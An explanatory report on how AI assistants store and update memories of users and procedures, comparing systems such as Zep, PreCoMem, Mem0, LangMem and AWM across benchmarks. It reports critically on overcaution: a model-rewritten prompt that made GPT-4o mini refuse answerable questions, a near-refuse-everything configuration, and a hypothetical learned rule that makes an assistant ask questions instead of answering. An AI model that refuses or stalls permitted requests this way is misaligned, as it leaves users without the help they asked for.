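OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, describes an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, the model gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flashes, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. OpenAI picked the example, so it doesn't show how often users get this benefit.

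Stored facts can also make totals and comparisons easier, as in the earlier example of counting the user's trips, but only if the store keeps a separate line for each trip. If the program treats "planning a trip to Oslo" as an update to "planning a trip to Lisbon", the model will count one trip instead of two.

A profile also puts irrelevant facts into the prompt. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes planning a piece of creative writing with Gemini, which brought up a fictional country from an older, unrelated project. And once a store holds thousands of facts, the program has to search it, which brings back the difficulties of retrieval.

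### Overwrite, keep both or mark as replaced

When the user says in June that she now eats fish, the program has three main options:

| Method | Store after June | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Eats fish but no meat. | A careless rewrite loses the rule about meat, and the store no longer shows that she was ever vegetarian. |
| Keep both, with dates | March: vegetarian. June: eats fish. | A search may return only the March fact. |
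| Mark as replaced | Vegetarian (until June). Eats fish but no meat (since June). | The program may retire a fact that is still true. |

*GASim* (2026) describes two versions of Mem0. In the standard version, a model adds, updates or deletes facts. The graph version marks an outdated relationship as invalid but keeps it in the store.

Wu and colleagues found that in August 2024, ChatGPT usually saved a fact as soon as the user revealed it, but often overwrote it later with an altered version while compressing the history. On questions that required information from several sessions, ChatGPT answered 64.7% correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 44.1% with GPT-4o. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 questions, so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

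A stored fact can be wrong for several reasons, and overwriting treats them all alike. The user may have changed, as with her diet. The fact may have gone out of date, as when the Lisbon trip ends and she never mentions it again. Or it may never have been true, because she was joking or the model misunderstood her. In the last case the old fact should be deleted from her history, but in the other two it should stay with an end date.

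### When a fact held and when the system learned it

Zep separates these cases by recording two kinds of time. It stores facts in a temporal knowledge graph, a network of people and things linked by dated facts. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes three levels in this graph: the raw messages, the people, things and facts extracted from them, and summaries of related clusters. Each link has four timestamps. Two mark when the fact began and stopped being true, and two mark when the system recorded and retired it.

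Suppose that on 14 June the user says she has been eating fish since 1 May. The graph could then hold the following:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 10 March | 1 May | 10 March | 14 June |
| Eats fish but no meat | 1 May | – | 14 June | – |

A fact was true at time $t$ if

$$t_{\text{valid}} \le t < t_{\text{invalid}},$$

and the system treated it as current at time $t$ if

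$$t'_{\text{created}} \le t < t'_{\text{expired}}.$$

For 20 May, the first test gives "eats fish but no meat" and the second gives "vegetarian", so the assistant can explain why it suggested a vegetarian restaurant that day even though she had already started eating fish. If each fact had only one date, the two answers would be hard to tell apart.

The accuracy of the timestamps depends on the model that extracts them. It has to detect that the June statement conflicts with the March one, work out the date of the change and carry over the rule about meat. The search also has to use the dates. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. If so, a search for the user's diet can return both facts, and the answering model has to determine which is current.

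### How guesses become facts, and how facts fade

Some facts about a user come from a pattern instead of a single statement. If she turns down three noisy restaurants, she probably prefers quiet ones, though she never said so. PreCoMem, the system by Zhong and colleagues that stores weighted beliefs, saves such a guess and waits for more evidence.

Each belief has a weight $w$ from 0 to 1 and is either a hypothesis or a fact. What happens when a message arrives depends on $x$, the message's departure from the retrieved beliefs multiplied by the reliability score $\rho$ described earlier:

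| $x$ | Update |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Strengthen the beliefs that the message supports. |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Save a new hypothesis. |
| Above 0.6 | Save a new fact with a weight of 0.85 and weaken the beliefs it contradicts. |

A hypothesis that the model has inferred starts between 0.50 and 0.59, and one that restates something the user said starts between 0.60 and 0.70. Each supporting message then raises the weight:

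$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(1 - w)$$

Here $\eta$ is a model's rating of how strongly the message supports the belief. If "prefers quiet restaurants" starts with a weight of 0.55 and $\eta$ is 0.3 for each message, the weight rises to 0.69, 0.78 and then 0.85. A hypothesis becomes a fact at 0.80, so this one needs three supporting messages.

A hypothesis fades without support. After each round, the system multiplies its weight by $e^{-0.05a}$, where $a$ is the number of rounds since the last support. These reductions compound, so after ten rounds without support, the weight of the guess about quiet restaurants would drop from 0.55 to 0.04. This seems too fast for a preference that comes up once a month, because a frequent user could go through hundreds of rounds between restaurant requests. Hypotheses about events the user stated outright can be exempt from fading.

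A contradicted fact loses weight according to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,e^{-x\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how badly the new message conflicts with the fact. Suppose "vegetarian" has a weight of 0.9, $x$ is 0.7 and $\zeta$ is 1. The weight falls to 0.45. PreCoMem multiplies each belief's search score by its weight, so if the March and June facts have scores of 0.6 and 0.5 for the restaurant question, they end up at 0.27 and 0.43. The newer fact now ranks first, which similarity alone didn't achieve.

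However, the formula for $\rho$ suggests that this correction will be rare. The departure score can't exceed 1, so $x$ can't exceed 0.6 unless $\rho$ does. With ten beliefs, if the bottom nine score equally, the top one needs about 80% of the total score for $\rho$ to exceed 0.6. If a user has several stored beliefs about food, their scores would seldom be that lopsided. "I eat fish now" would more likely enter as a hypothesis with a weight of about 0.65, and "vegetarian" would stay at 0.9 and keep ranking first until she mentioned fish again.

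The researchers' own tests fit this reading. Their benchmark, DiMoBench, contains five artificial conversations of 350 turns in which the user's attitude gradually reverses. After the reversal, PreCoMem recovered to 84% accuracy, three rival systems levelled off at 78% to 80%, and Mem0 ended at 54%. Removing the hypotheses lowered PreCoMem's final score to 72%, while removing the correction step lowered it only to 77%. The benchmark suits a system designed for gradual change, but PreCoMem also beat the next-best system by 4.8 points on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts.

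The fixed formulas seem to help too. When Zhong and colleagues let the same model make the whole update decision, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on LoCoMo and 3.2 on LongMemEval.

Letting unused memories fade is an older idea. MemoryBank, an early memory system for chatbots, borrowed the forgetting curve of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is how much of a memory remains, $t$ is the time since the program last used it, and $S$ is a strength that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. If $t$ is in days, a memory with a strength of 1 is almost gone after a week without use, while one with a strength of 5 keeps about a quarter of its value. But use is a poor guide to importance, since a user's seafood allergy shouldn't fade from memory just because they haven't asked about dinner lately.

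Deleting weak beliefs may bring little benefit beyond saving space. When Zhong and colleagues deleted every belief with a weight below 0.05, the average store for a LoCoMo conversation shrank from 287 items to 168, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.57% to 73.51%. The deleted beliefs had rarely ranked high enough to be included in the prompt.

### Accepting true updates and resisting false ones

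A system that accepts every new statement will keep up with changes in the user's diet, but it will also store every mistake. Ding and Wu (2026) measured both tendencies in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, using MEMPROBE, a test adapted from experiments on human memory.

In the classic interference experiment, people learn pairs of words, such as "table" and "river", and then learn a new partner for the same word, such as "table" and "candle". Someone who answers "river" when asked for the newer partner has failed to update. Someone who answers "candle" when asked for the older one has lost the history. MEMPROBE uses this design and three others. The examples here are illustrative:

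| Experiment | Example with the user's diet |
|---|---|
| Interference | She starts eating fish, then mentions that her brother eats meat. |
| Misinformation | The assistant wrongly remarks that she eats chicken. |
| Consolidation strength | She has said five times that she avoids meat, and a friend's message hints otherwise. |
| Reconsolidation window | The assistant reminds her that she avoids meat, and she then wonders aloud about trying chicken. |

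The test has 56 episodes, 14 for each experiment, with an average of 22 sessions and four questions per episode. In half of them the system should accept an update, and in the other half it should keep the original fact. The facts include gym memberships, project owners and software tool settings. Each system received the sessions in order, and Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions from what the system retrieved.

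| System | Episodes with a true update | Episodes with a false or weak one | Earlier value | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 91.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 96% | 64.5% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 68% | 46.8% |
| Zep | 58.9% | 66.1% | 96% | 41.9% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 89% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 71% | 17.7% |

The first two columns give accuracy on all the questions in those episodes, including questions about where a value came from. Mem0's 28.6% therefore doesn't mean that it rejected 71% of true updates.

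Zep and LangMem have similar totals but miss different kinds of questions. On questions about the earlier value, Zep got 27 of 28 right and LangMem got 19. On questions about the current value, Zep got 37 of 56 and LangMem got 45, though that gap could be chance. Zep seems to preserve history well, but the answering model still has to identify which fact is current.

All six systems were much better at remembering values than who had supplied them and whether the user had accepted them. Ding and Wu checked every wrong answer about sources. In 20 of Mem0's errors, the retrieved text no longer contained the source, compared with two of A-Mem's. In another six to nine errors per system, the text contained the source but the model failed to use it. Grush gives an everyday example of this kind of loss. While Grush was planning real investments, an assistant brought up a stock from an earlier make-believe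 investing exercise, along with its supposed gain.

A-Mem scored 88.4% in total, almost the same as the 88.8% that Gemini scored with the full episode. A-Mem keeps the original messages, so this agrees with the evidence for storing raw text. But its rank is hard to reconcile with the results on LoCoMo, where Zhong and colleagues measured 48.9% for A-Mem with GPT-4.1, the lowest of ten systems, and 67.2% for Mem0. The length of the histories may explain part of the reversal, because a search that returns a few notes could cover much of a 22-session episode but only a small part of a LoCoMo conversation with hundreds of turns.

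Keeping raw text wasn't enough. In 12 episodes, the reason for a change appeared in one session and the new value in another. For example, a user might say "My doctor wants me to change my diet" and, some sessions later, "So it's fish from now on". With plain retrieval of whole sessions, the model gave the correct current value in one of the 12 episodes. When the researchers supplied the relevant sessions directly, it did so in 11.

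Ding and Wu repeated the test with 40 new episodes, different kinds of facts and another answering model. A-Mem again came first, with 95.5%, and Mem0 last, with 42.8%. MemoryOS moved from fifth place to third, so the order in the middle isn't reliable. Both sets of episodes are artificial and fairly short. The systems rank in mostly the same order in all four experiments, so the experiments probably don't measure four separate abilities.

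### What the large assistants do now

ChatGPT has moved from a list of saved facts towards a profile that it revises in the background. The list, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and its entries went stale. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI admitting that entries could also contradict each other. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats to build and revise memories. A new version in June 2026 made dreaming the basis of the whole memory system.

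Dreaming can update a fact even when the user says nothing new. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The same process could fix the profile's outdated line about Lisbon. It could also create a false memory if the user cancelled the trip without telling the assistant. OpenAI reports that the new version is better at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current, but these results come from its own tests.

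Users can read and correct a summary of these memories. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, though, the summary may leave out details, and the list of sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the profile includes ChatGPT's inferences, and that a wrong inference is harder to spot than a wrong statement. The Tech Times UK article *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. ChatGPT had initiated most of them, and they often contained psychological or personal information.

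Some users preferred the list because they could control exactly what was on it. One person in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had used it as "a lightweight configuration layer", with explicit entries that set how ChatGPT should behave. Users can switch back to the list where the option is available.

Deleting a fact from ChatGPT's memory takes several steps. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but leaves the source in place. To remove the fact, OpenAI tells users to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chats that mention it, and remove it from any files or connected apps. A saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted, and if the chat is kept, the background process could presumably learn the fact from it again. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30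 days.

Gemini used to show users a clean list of its memories, but Grush reports that an activity log has largely replaced it. Grush warns that Gemini and Claude may keep an old editing rule after the user gives them a new one, and switch between the two. Telling the assistant explicitly that the new rule replaces the old one makes this less likely.

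## What does a procedural store help a model do?

A procedural store gives a model steps and warnings that it would otherwise have to work out again for each task. Instructions from human experts have substantially raised success rates on specialised work. Instructions that models write for themselves have helped in some tests and hurt performance in others. Very little of this evidence comes from conversation.

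### Forms of stored know-how

Know-how stored outside the weights takes several forms. For the user who wants a restaurant, they might look like this:

| Form | Example | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | "You help the user plan her week. Check her latest statement about food before suggesting a place to eat." | In every session |
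| List of rules | "Ask which city she means if she has not said." | In every session, or when a search finds the rule |
| Workflow | Look up her diet, settle the city and date, search for places that fit, check that they are open. | When the task resembles an earlier one |
| Reusable code | A function that takes a diet, a city and a date and returns a list of open restaurants | When the model calls the function |
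| Skill file | A folder of instructions for booking restaurants, perhaps with code | When the folder's one-line description fits the task |

### How LangMem rewrites a prompt

LangMem, LangChain's memory library, stores what it learns about procedures in the system prompt. LangChain's *Prompt Optimization API Reference* describes the process, which has four steps:

1. The developer collects past conversations and can attach feedback to each, such as a score, a comment or a corrected answer.
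2. If the assistant's instructions are split into several named prompts, a model acting as a "credit assigner" decides which of them need to change.
3. A model criticises each of those prompts in light of the conversations and rewrites it.
4. The developer replaces the old prompt with the new one, which applies to every later conversation.

The version that uses the least compute does the third step in a single model call. The most thorough version separates criticism from rewriting and takes two to ten calls. Developers can also attach guidance to a prompt, such as an instruction to make minimal changes.

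LangChain's *How to Optimize a Prompt* gives an example of optimizing the prompt "You are a planetary science expert" using three conversations. One answer, about the moons of Mars, has a score of 0.9 and a comment that it should include more details and recommend follow-up questions. All three versions of the optimizer turned this comment into a general rule to offer two or three follow-up questions. One of the new prompts also added an unrequested rule to include the historical significance of every planetary body.

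In LangChain's announcement of LangMem, the feedback says that an answer about Mars missed key information about its moons, but the new prompt shown doesn't mention moons. These examples demonstrate the software but don't measure whether the new prompts lead to better answers.

### Workflows learned from experience

*Voyager* (2023) was an early system that stored procedures as code. Its agent played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program worked, the agent saved it in a library, indexed by an embedding of its description. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the agent could build complex skills from simple ones.

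*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to websites, storing written steps instead of programs. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, a model extracts the routines that other tasks might share and replaces specific details with placeholders. "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address" might yield a workflow for finding a product, with `{product-name}` in place of the cat food. New workflows can build on earlier ones. In one case, the agent learned to find a place by its name and later extended those steps to get the place's zip code.

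With GPT-4, this method (AWM) completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a test of web agents. The best earlier agent without human-written workflows completed 23.5%, and a version of that agent that read pages in the same format as AWM completed 15.0%. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a workflow from one task could nearly solve another. When the researchers kept only one task per template, AWM still led by 33.2% to 20.5%.

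AWM did much less for newer models. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, compared it with their own method on 684 WebArena tasks:

| Model | No memory | Past successful attempts | AWM workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

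ReasoningBank stores strategies instead of exact steps. After each attempt, a model writes up to three short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. On 187 shopping tasks, including lessons from failures raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, or about six more tasks. The agent also has to discuss whether each retrieved item is relevant before it acts, which may protect it from some bad advice.

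The comparison may understate AWM, because Ouyang and colleagues tested every method with ReasoningBank's search, which by default retrieves memories from only one past task. The original AWM put all its workflows for a website into the prompt. ReasoningBank's gain also looks fragile in the later test by Ye and colleagues, where the agent did worse with it than with no memory when the tasks were shuffled. ReasoningBank did help with coding, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

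*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving models correct solutions to training tasks: as a general script, as the complete record of the steps, or as both. The table covers the household game ALFWorld and TravelPlanner, where the score is for meeting hard constraints such as a budget.

| Test and model | No memory | Script | Full record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
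| ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 42.1 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 53.6 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 77.2 |
| TravelPlanner, GPT-4o | 12.9 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| TravelPlanner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.1 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
| TravelPlanner, Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |

Household tasks repeat the same few actions, so an old solution is a good guide to a new one. A travel plan has to meet the current user's requirements, and memory lowered the two stronger models' scores on travel planning. GPT-4o also took about three fewer steps with memory, so it may have relied on old plans instead of checking the new request. Because the stored solutions were all correct, the experiment doesn't show how well an agent learns from its own mistakes.

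### Why the key is the task

A procedure is useful when the model has to do the same kind of task again, so the procedural store needs keys that describe kinds of task. The steps for booking a restaurant would help with booking a hotel but not with writing a vegetarian recipe, even though the recipe is closer in topic. The semantic store needs keys about topics, because a fact about the user's diet can matter for a restaurant, a recipe or a flight.

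Fang and colleagues therefore compare the new task with old tasks, not with the text of the procedures. If $m_i$ is the procedure from task $t_i$ and $\phi$ is the embedding model, the program retrieves $m_j$, where

$$j = \arg\max_i\ \cos\big(\phi(t_{\text{new}}),\ \phi(t_i)\big).$$

ReasoningBank does the same with the user's request, AWM groups workflows by website, and a skill file has a description of the work it is for.

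Experiments support careful matching less strongly than one might expect. On TravelPlanner's common-sense score, GPT-4o got 71.9 without memory, 74.6 with randomly chosen memories, 73.4 with memories matched on the whole request and 76.0 with memories matched on keywords from the request. But every task in TravelPlanner is a travel plan, so even a random memory is about the right kind of task. Matching should matter more in a store that covers many kinds of work. Keywords also beat the whole request by one or two points with the other two models. In LongMemEval, by contrast, adding keywords to short messages made retrieval worse. Keywords may suit task descriptions better because a task description usually states its main subject directly.

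Tasks that sound alike can also have opposite goals. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in ScienceWorld, a text game about science. Its memory returned a procedure for a similar-sounding task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. The ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to as much as 96.7 when similar-sounding procedures were linked so that the search also returned a warning and the right procedure.

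### Do models write instructions as well as people do?

The largest direct test so far favours skills written by people. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents skill files for 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Each skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes code. The agent can read a one-line description of each skill and open the full instructions if they seem relevant.

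Skills that human contributors selected or wrote raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already know more about software. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

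Three agents also tried the tasks with skills that a model had written:

| Agent | No skills | Model-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The model-written skills were clearly worse than the human ones, but it is less clear that they did harm. The agent never looked at them in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, so something else about those runs must explain part of the drop. *SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the average loss was only 1.3 points. The models also wrote these skills from the task description, with instructions not to solve the task itself, so the result is weak evidence about systems such as AWM and ReasoningBank, which learn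 from completed attempts.

Repository context files, such as AGENTS.md, tell coding agents how to work on a particular software project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4%, and model-written files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). Model-written files also raised costs by 23%, because the agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

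*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that context files had no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs, whether the agent always received the instructions or looked them up when needed. When agents failed, it was usually because they couldn't write the right code, not because they lacked information about the project. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of several points.

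Human-written instructions therefore seem to help most when they contain something the model doesn't know. Extra length doesn't make up for a lack of new information. In SkillsBench, short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while the longest added 0.7, though only five tasks had skills that long. In practice, agents also have to pick skills from a large library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a planned benchmark that will test this, notes that almost all existing evidence comes from skills chosen by hand for the task.

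### What one restaurant request can teach

A model that rewrites the system prompt after the user's objection in September could draw several rules from it:

| Rule | What happens later |
|---|---|
| Before suggesting a place to eat, check the user's most recent statement about her diet. | The rule works, and keeps working if her diet changes again. |
| Suggest restaurants that serve fish. | The assistant suggests a seafood restaurant for a team dinner with an allergic colleague. |
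| Confirm the user's preferences before recommending anything. | She asks for a novel, a printer or a hotel and gets a question instead of an answer. |

All three rules fit the September conversation, and nothing in that conversation shows which is too broad.

A wrong fact usually does less damage than a wrong rule. If the semantic store wrongly records that she eats chicken, the error matters only when she asks about food, even if it is in every prompt, and she will probably notice it when the assistant suggests a chicken dish. The model applies a rule in the system prompt to every later session. If 4 of her next 100 sessions are about food and 30 ask for a recommendation, the wrong fact can affect 4 sessions and the rule about confirming preferences can affect 30. She may also take the constant questions for the assistant's normal manner and never correct them.

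A bad rule can do more damage if users share procedures, which LangMem allows, because it then reaches all of them. But sharing can also help, as *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found that procedures from one user's tasks moderately improved results on another user's very different tasks.

The best rule in the table tells the model to look up the user's diet and doesn't state what the diet is. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows the problem with storing the value itself. In one puzzle game, the direction of a control reversed between levels 4 and 5, and again on level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5. In two of them, it then rewrote its code so that the direction had to be supplied each time. In the third, it only corrected the stored value, and was wrong again on level 6.

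A bad rule doesn't always cause trouble. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) gave web agents procedures that no longer fitted the task and found none of the errors it had predicted. The tasks were short, and the current page contained all the information the agent needed. By the same logic, the fish rule would probably do no harm if the user mentioned her colleague's allergy in the request, but it could be dangerous if she assumed the assistant remembered the allergy.

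### Rules that get worse with rewriting

LangMem and similar systems can rewrite their instructions repeatedly, and each rewrite may drop the conditions under which a rule applies. For example, "suggest fish when she is choosing for herself" can become "suggest fish". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes declining performance partly to this loss of conditions, and also to merging lessons from unrelated tasks and fitting lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples.

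In an online shopping test, the success rate was 64% with workflows that AWM drew from 8 examples, but 20% with workflows from 128 examples, the same as with no memory. When the original records of the attempts were used instead of workflows, adding examples hurt the success rate much less.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 update its lessons after each of a series of visual puzzles, with the correct solutions available every time. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory in at least one of ten tries, its average success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes of updates. Writing the lessons from all the solutions at once caused no such drop on a smaller set of puzzles, which suggests that the repeated piecemeal updates caused it.

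Giving agents full control of their memory didn't prevent the decline:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The middle column shows each model's best score, so part of the later fall may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its no-memory score, but two of the four models finished about ten points below theirs.

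Keeping the original attempts makes these errors easier to repair, because a model can use the attempts to rebuild a damaged rule. In another test, agents that could either keep raw records or condense them mostly kept them raw, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything.

### Little of this comes from conversation

These experiments tested agents on tasks whose results a program can check, such as using websites, writing code and playing games, but most conversations have no such check.

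*MemoryBench* (2025) comes closest to ordinary use. It tests whether systems can learn procedures from simulated users' feedback on tasks in several languages and fields. Existing memory systems used that feedback poorly. However, the simulated users were language models, and real users may give vaguer feedback or none. Terranova and colleagues tried prompt rewriting on LoCoMo, where systems answer questions about an old conversation, which is a narrower task than helping someone through a new one.

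## Which store helps most when all three are tried on the same questions?

Event records help most, partly because the questions in these comparisons are about past conversations. Stored facts help somewhat less. Saved instructions have little bearing on such questions, so a low score doesn't show that a procedural store is useless.

### Six ways to answer LoCoMo's questions

In 2025, Terranova and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on LoCoMo. They used one of the ten conversations, with its 199 questions, to create attempt records and rewrite the prompt. They then tested GPT-4o mini and instruction-tuned versions of two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the 1,787 questions about the other nine conversations. Each score is the average F1 over five runs.

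They tried six set-ups:

1. Full context: the whole conversation.
2. Plain retrieval: the ten most similar past messages.
3. A-Mem: the ten most similar notes.
4. Plain retrieval with a prompt that the model had rewritten after seeing its mistakes.
5. Plain retrieval with the three most similar attempt records.
6. Plain retrieval with both the rewritten prompt and the attempt records.

The retrieved messages are a record of events, and none of the six set-ups has a separate store of facts, so the study can't show how a fact store compares with the others.

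These are GPT-4o mini's scores, under the paper's own category names, which may be partly swapped:

| Set-up | "Single-hop" | "Multi-hop" | "Temporal" | "Open domain" | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 31.79 | 19.87 | 12.19 | 55.90 | 52.94 |
| Plain retrieval | 29.98 | 31.75 | 11.59 | 49.41 | 84.28 |
| A-Mem | 24.54 | 25.65 | 8.06 | 37.39 | 64.93 |
| Retrieval, rewritten prompt | 15.55 | 13.17 | 6.53 | 22.76 | 93.08 |
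| Retrieval, attempt records | 32.21 | 40.73 | 12.20 | 51.94 | 77.64 |
| Retrieval, both | 32.05 | 40.97 | 11.28 | 51.75 | 76.61 |

Attempt records raised the "multi-hop" score by nine points and scores in the other answerable categories by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Weighted by LoCoMo's question counts, the average gain on answerable questions is three to four points, whether or not the names are swapped. Including the unanswerable questions reduces the average gain to about one point.

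If the names are swapped, the nine-point gain is on questions about dates, and some of it may come from formatting. If the reference answer is "12 September 2022" and the model replies "last Monday", the reply gets an F1 of zero even if the model found the right message. Three worked examples with the dates written out would show the model which format to use. The study didn't test examples without reflections, so we can't tell whether the reflections added anything.

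A-Mem did worse than plain retrieval in every column. Its notes may not be the only cause, because A-Mem also used a different embedding model from the other set-ups. It did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where they gave GPT-4o-mini many more notes and worded the prompt differently for some types of question. Terranova and colleagues used the same wording for every type.

The paper concludes that more capable models can make use of more complex memory. The ranks for Llama and Qwen partly support this, because A-Mem and attempt records did relatively poorly with the base versions. But GPT-4o mini gained nothing from A-Mem's extra complexity.

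The rewritten prompt roughly halved GPT-4o mini's scores on answerable questions while raising its score on unanswerable ones, probably because it made the model too ready to refuse. The paper prints a prompt that Qwen rewrote, which includes the phrase "No information available" four times. The last instance adds an exception, "unless explicitly asked to infer", which contradicts the earlier instructions.

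Adding attempt records to the rewritten prompt brought GPT-4o mini's scores back to almost exactly what they were with attempt records alone. The worked examples in the records seem to have outweighed the bad instructions in the prompt.

### Do attempt records teach a model its limits?

Terranova and colleagues say that attempt records help models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their evidence comes from the unanswerable questions, where a reply counts as correct if it contains "no information available". The scores below for answerable questions are simple averages over the four categories.

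| Model | Unanswerable, plain retrieval | Unanswerable, with attempt records | Answerable, plain retrieval | Answerable, with attempt records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.30 | 71.84 | 6.34 | 11.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.29 | 95.59 | 12.06 | 9.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.28 | 77.64 | 30.68 | 34.27 |

Only Llama's results support the claim. Qwen barely changed, and GPT-4o mini got worse at declining to answer.

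Llama may also have learned the expected wording of a refusal more than when to refuse. A correct refusal in different words, such as "The conversation doesn't say", would score zero. The prompt asked for the exact phrase, but a small model might follow an example more reliably than an instruction. Llama's other scores also suggest a problem with the format of its replies. With plain retrieval it averaged 6.34 on answerable questions, below its base version's 10.94, and with the full conversation it averaged 27.91.

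A model could get full marks on the unanswerable questions by refusing every question, so it also has to be judged on whether it replies when the history holds the answer. Llama with A-Mem came fairly close to refusing everything, scoring 65.28 on the unanswerable questions and between 2 and 4 on all the others. GPT-4o mini with plain retrieval did reasonably well on both kinds of question, and adding attempt records made it slightly more likely to answer either kind.

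Before each reflection, the researchers also showed the model the correct answer and its own F1 score, an advantage a deployed assistant wouldn't have. In its reflections, GPT-4o mini found no error in 68 of the 199 attempts. Of the errors it found, 47% were omissions and 27% were mistakes about dates. Without the correct answer, the model would have had to detect these errors itself, and models often judge their own wrong answers to be correct.

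The attempt records also came from the same benchmark as the test. The nine test conversations involve other people, so the records couldn't reveal the answers. But the same process generated both sets of questions, whereas a real user's next question may be nothing like the previous 199.

### Why the rewritten prompt helped with meetings

The rewritten prompt did much better on QMSum, in which models answer queries about real meetings with short summaries. Terranova and colleagues retrieved 20 passages per query and reported these F1 scores:

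| Set-up | Llama | Qwen | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 10.71 | 21.96 | 27.70 |
| Plain retrieval | 8.88 | 20.94 | 20.03 |
| Retrieval, rewritten prompt | 20.45 | 23.32 | 21.78 |
| Retrieval, attempt records | 18.86 | 23.99 | 24.16 |
| Retrieval, both | 19.19 | 23.97 | 23.89 |

Rewriting the prompt improved on plain retrieval for all three models and more than doubled Llama's score. The researchers explain that the original prompt asked for concise answers, but QMSum's reference summaries are long and detailed, so the models learned to write more.

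F1 rewards this strongly. Suppose a reference summary has 60 words and the model replies with ten, all of them in the reference. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/6, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 0.29$$

A 60-word reply in which only half the words match scores 0.5. A developer could have got much of the same gain by deleting the instruction to be brief.

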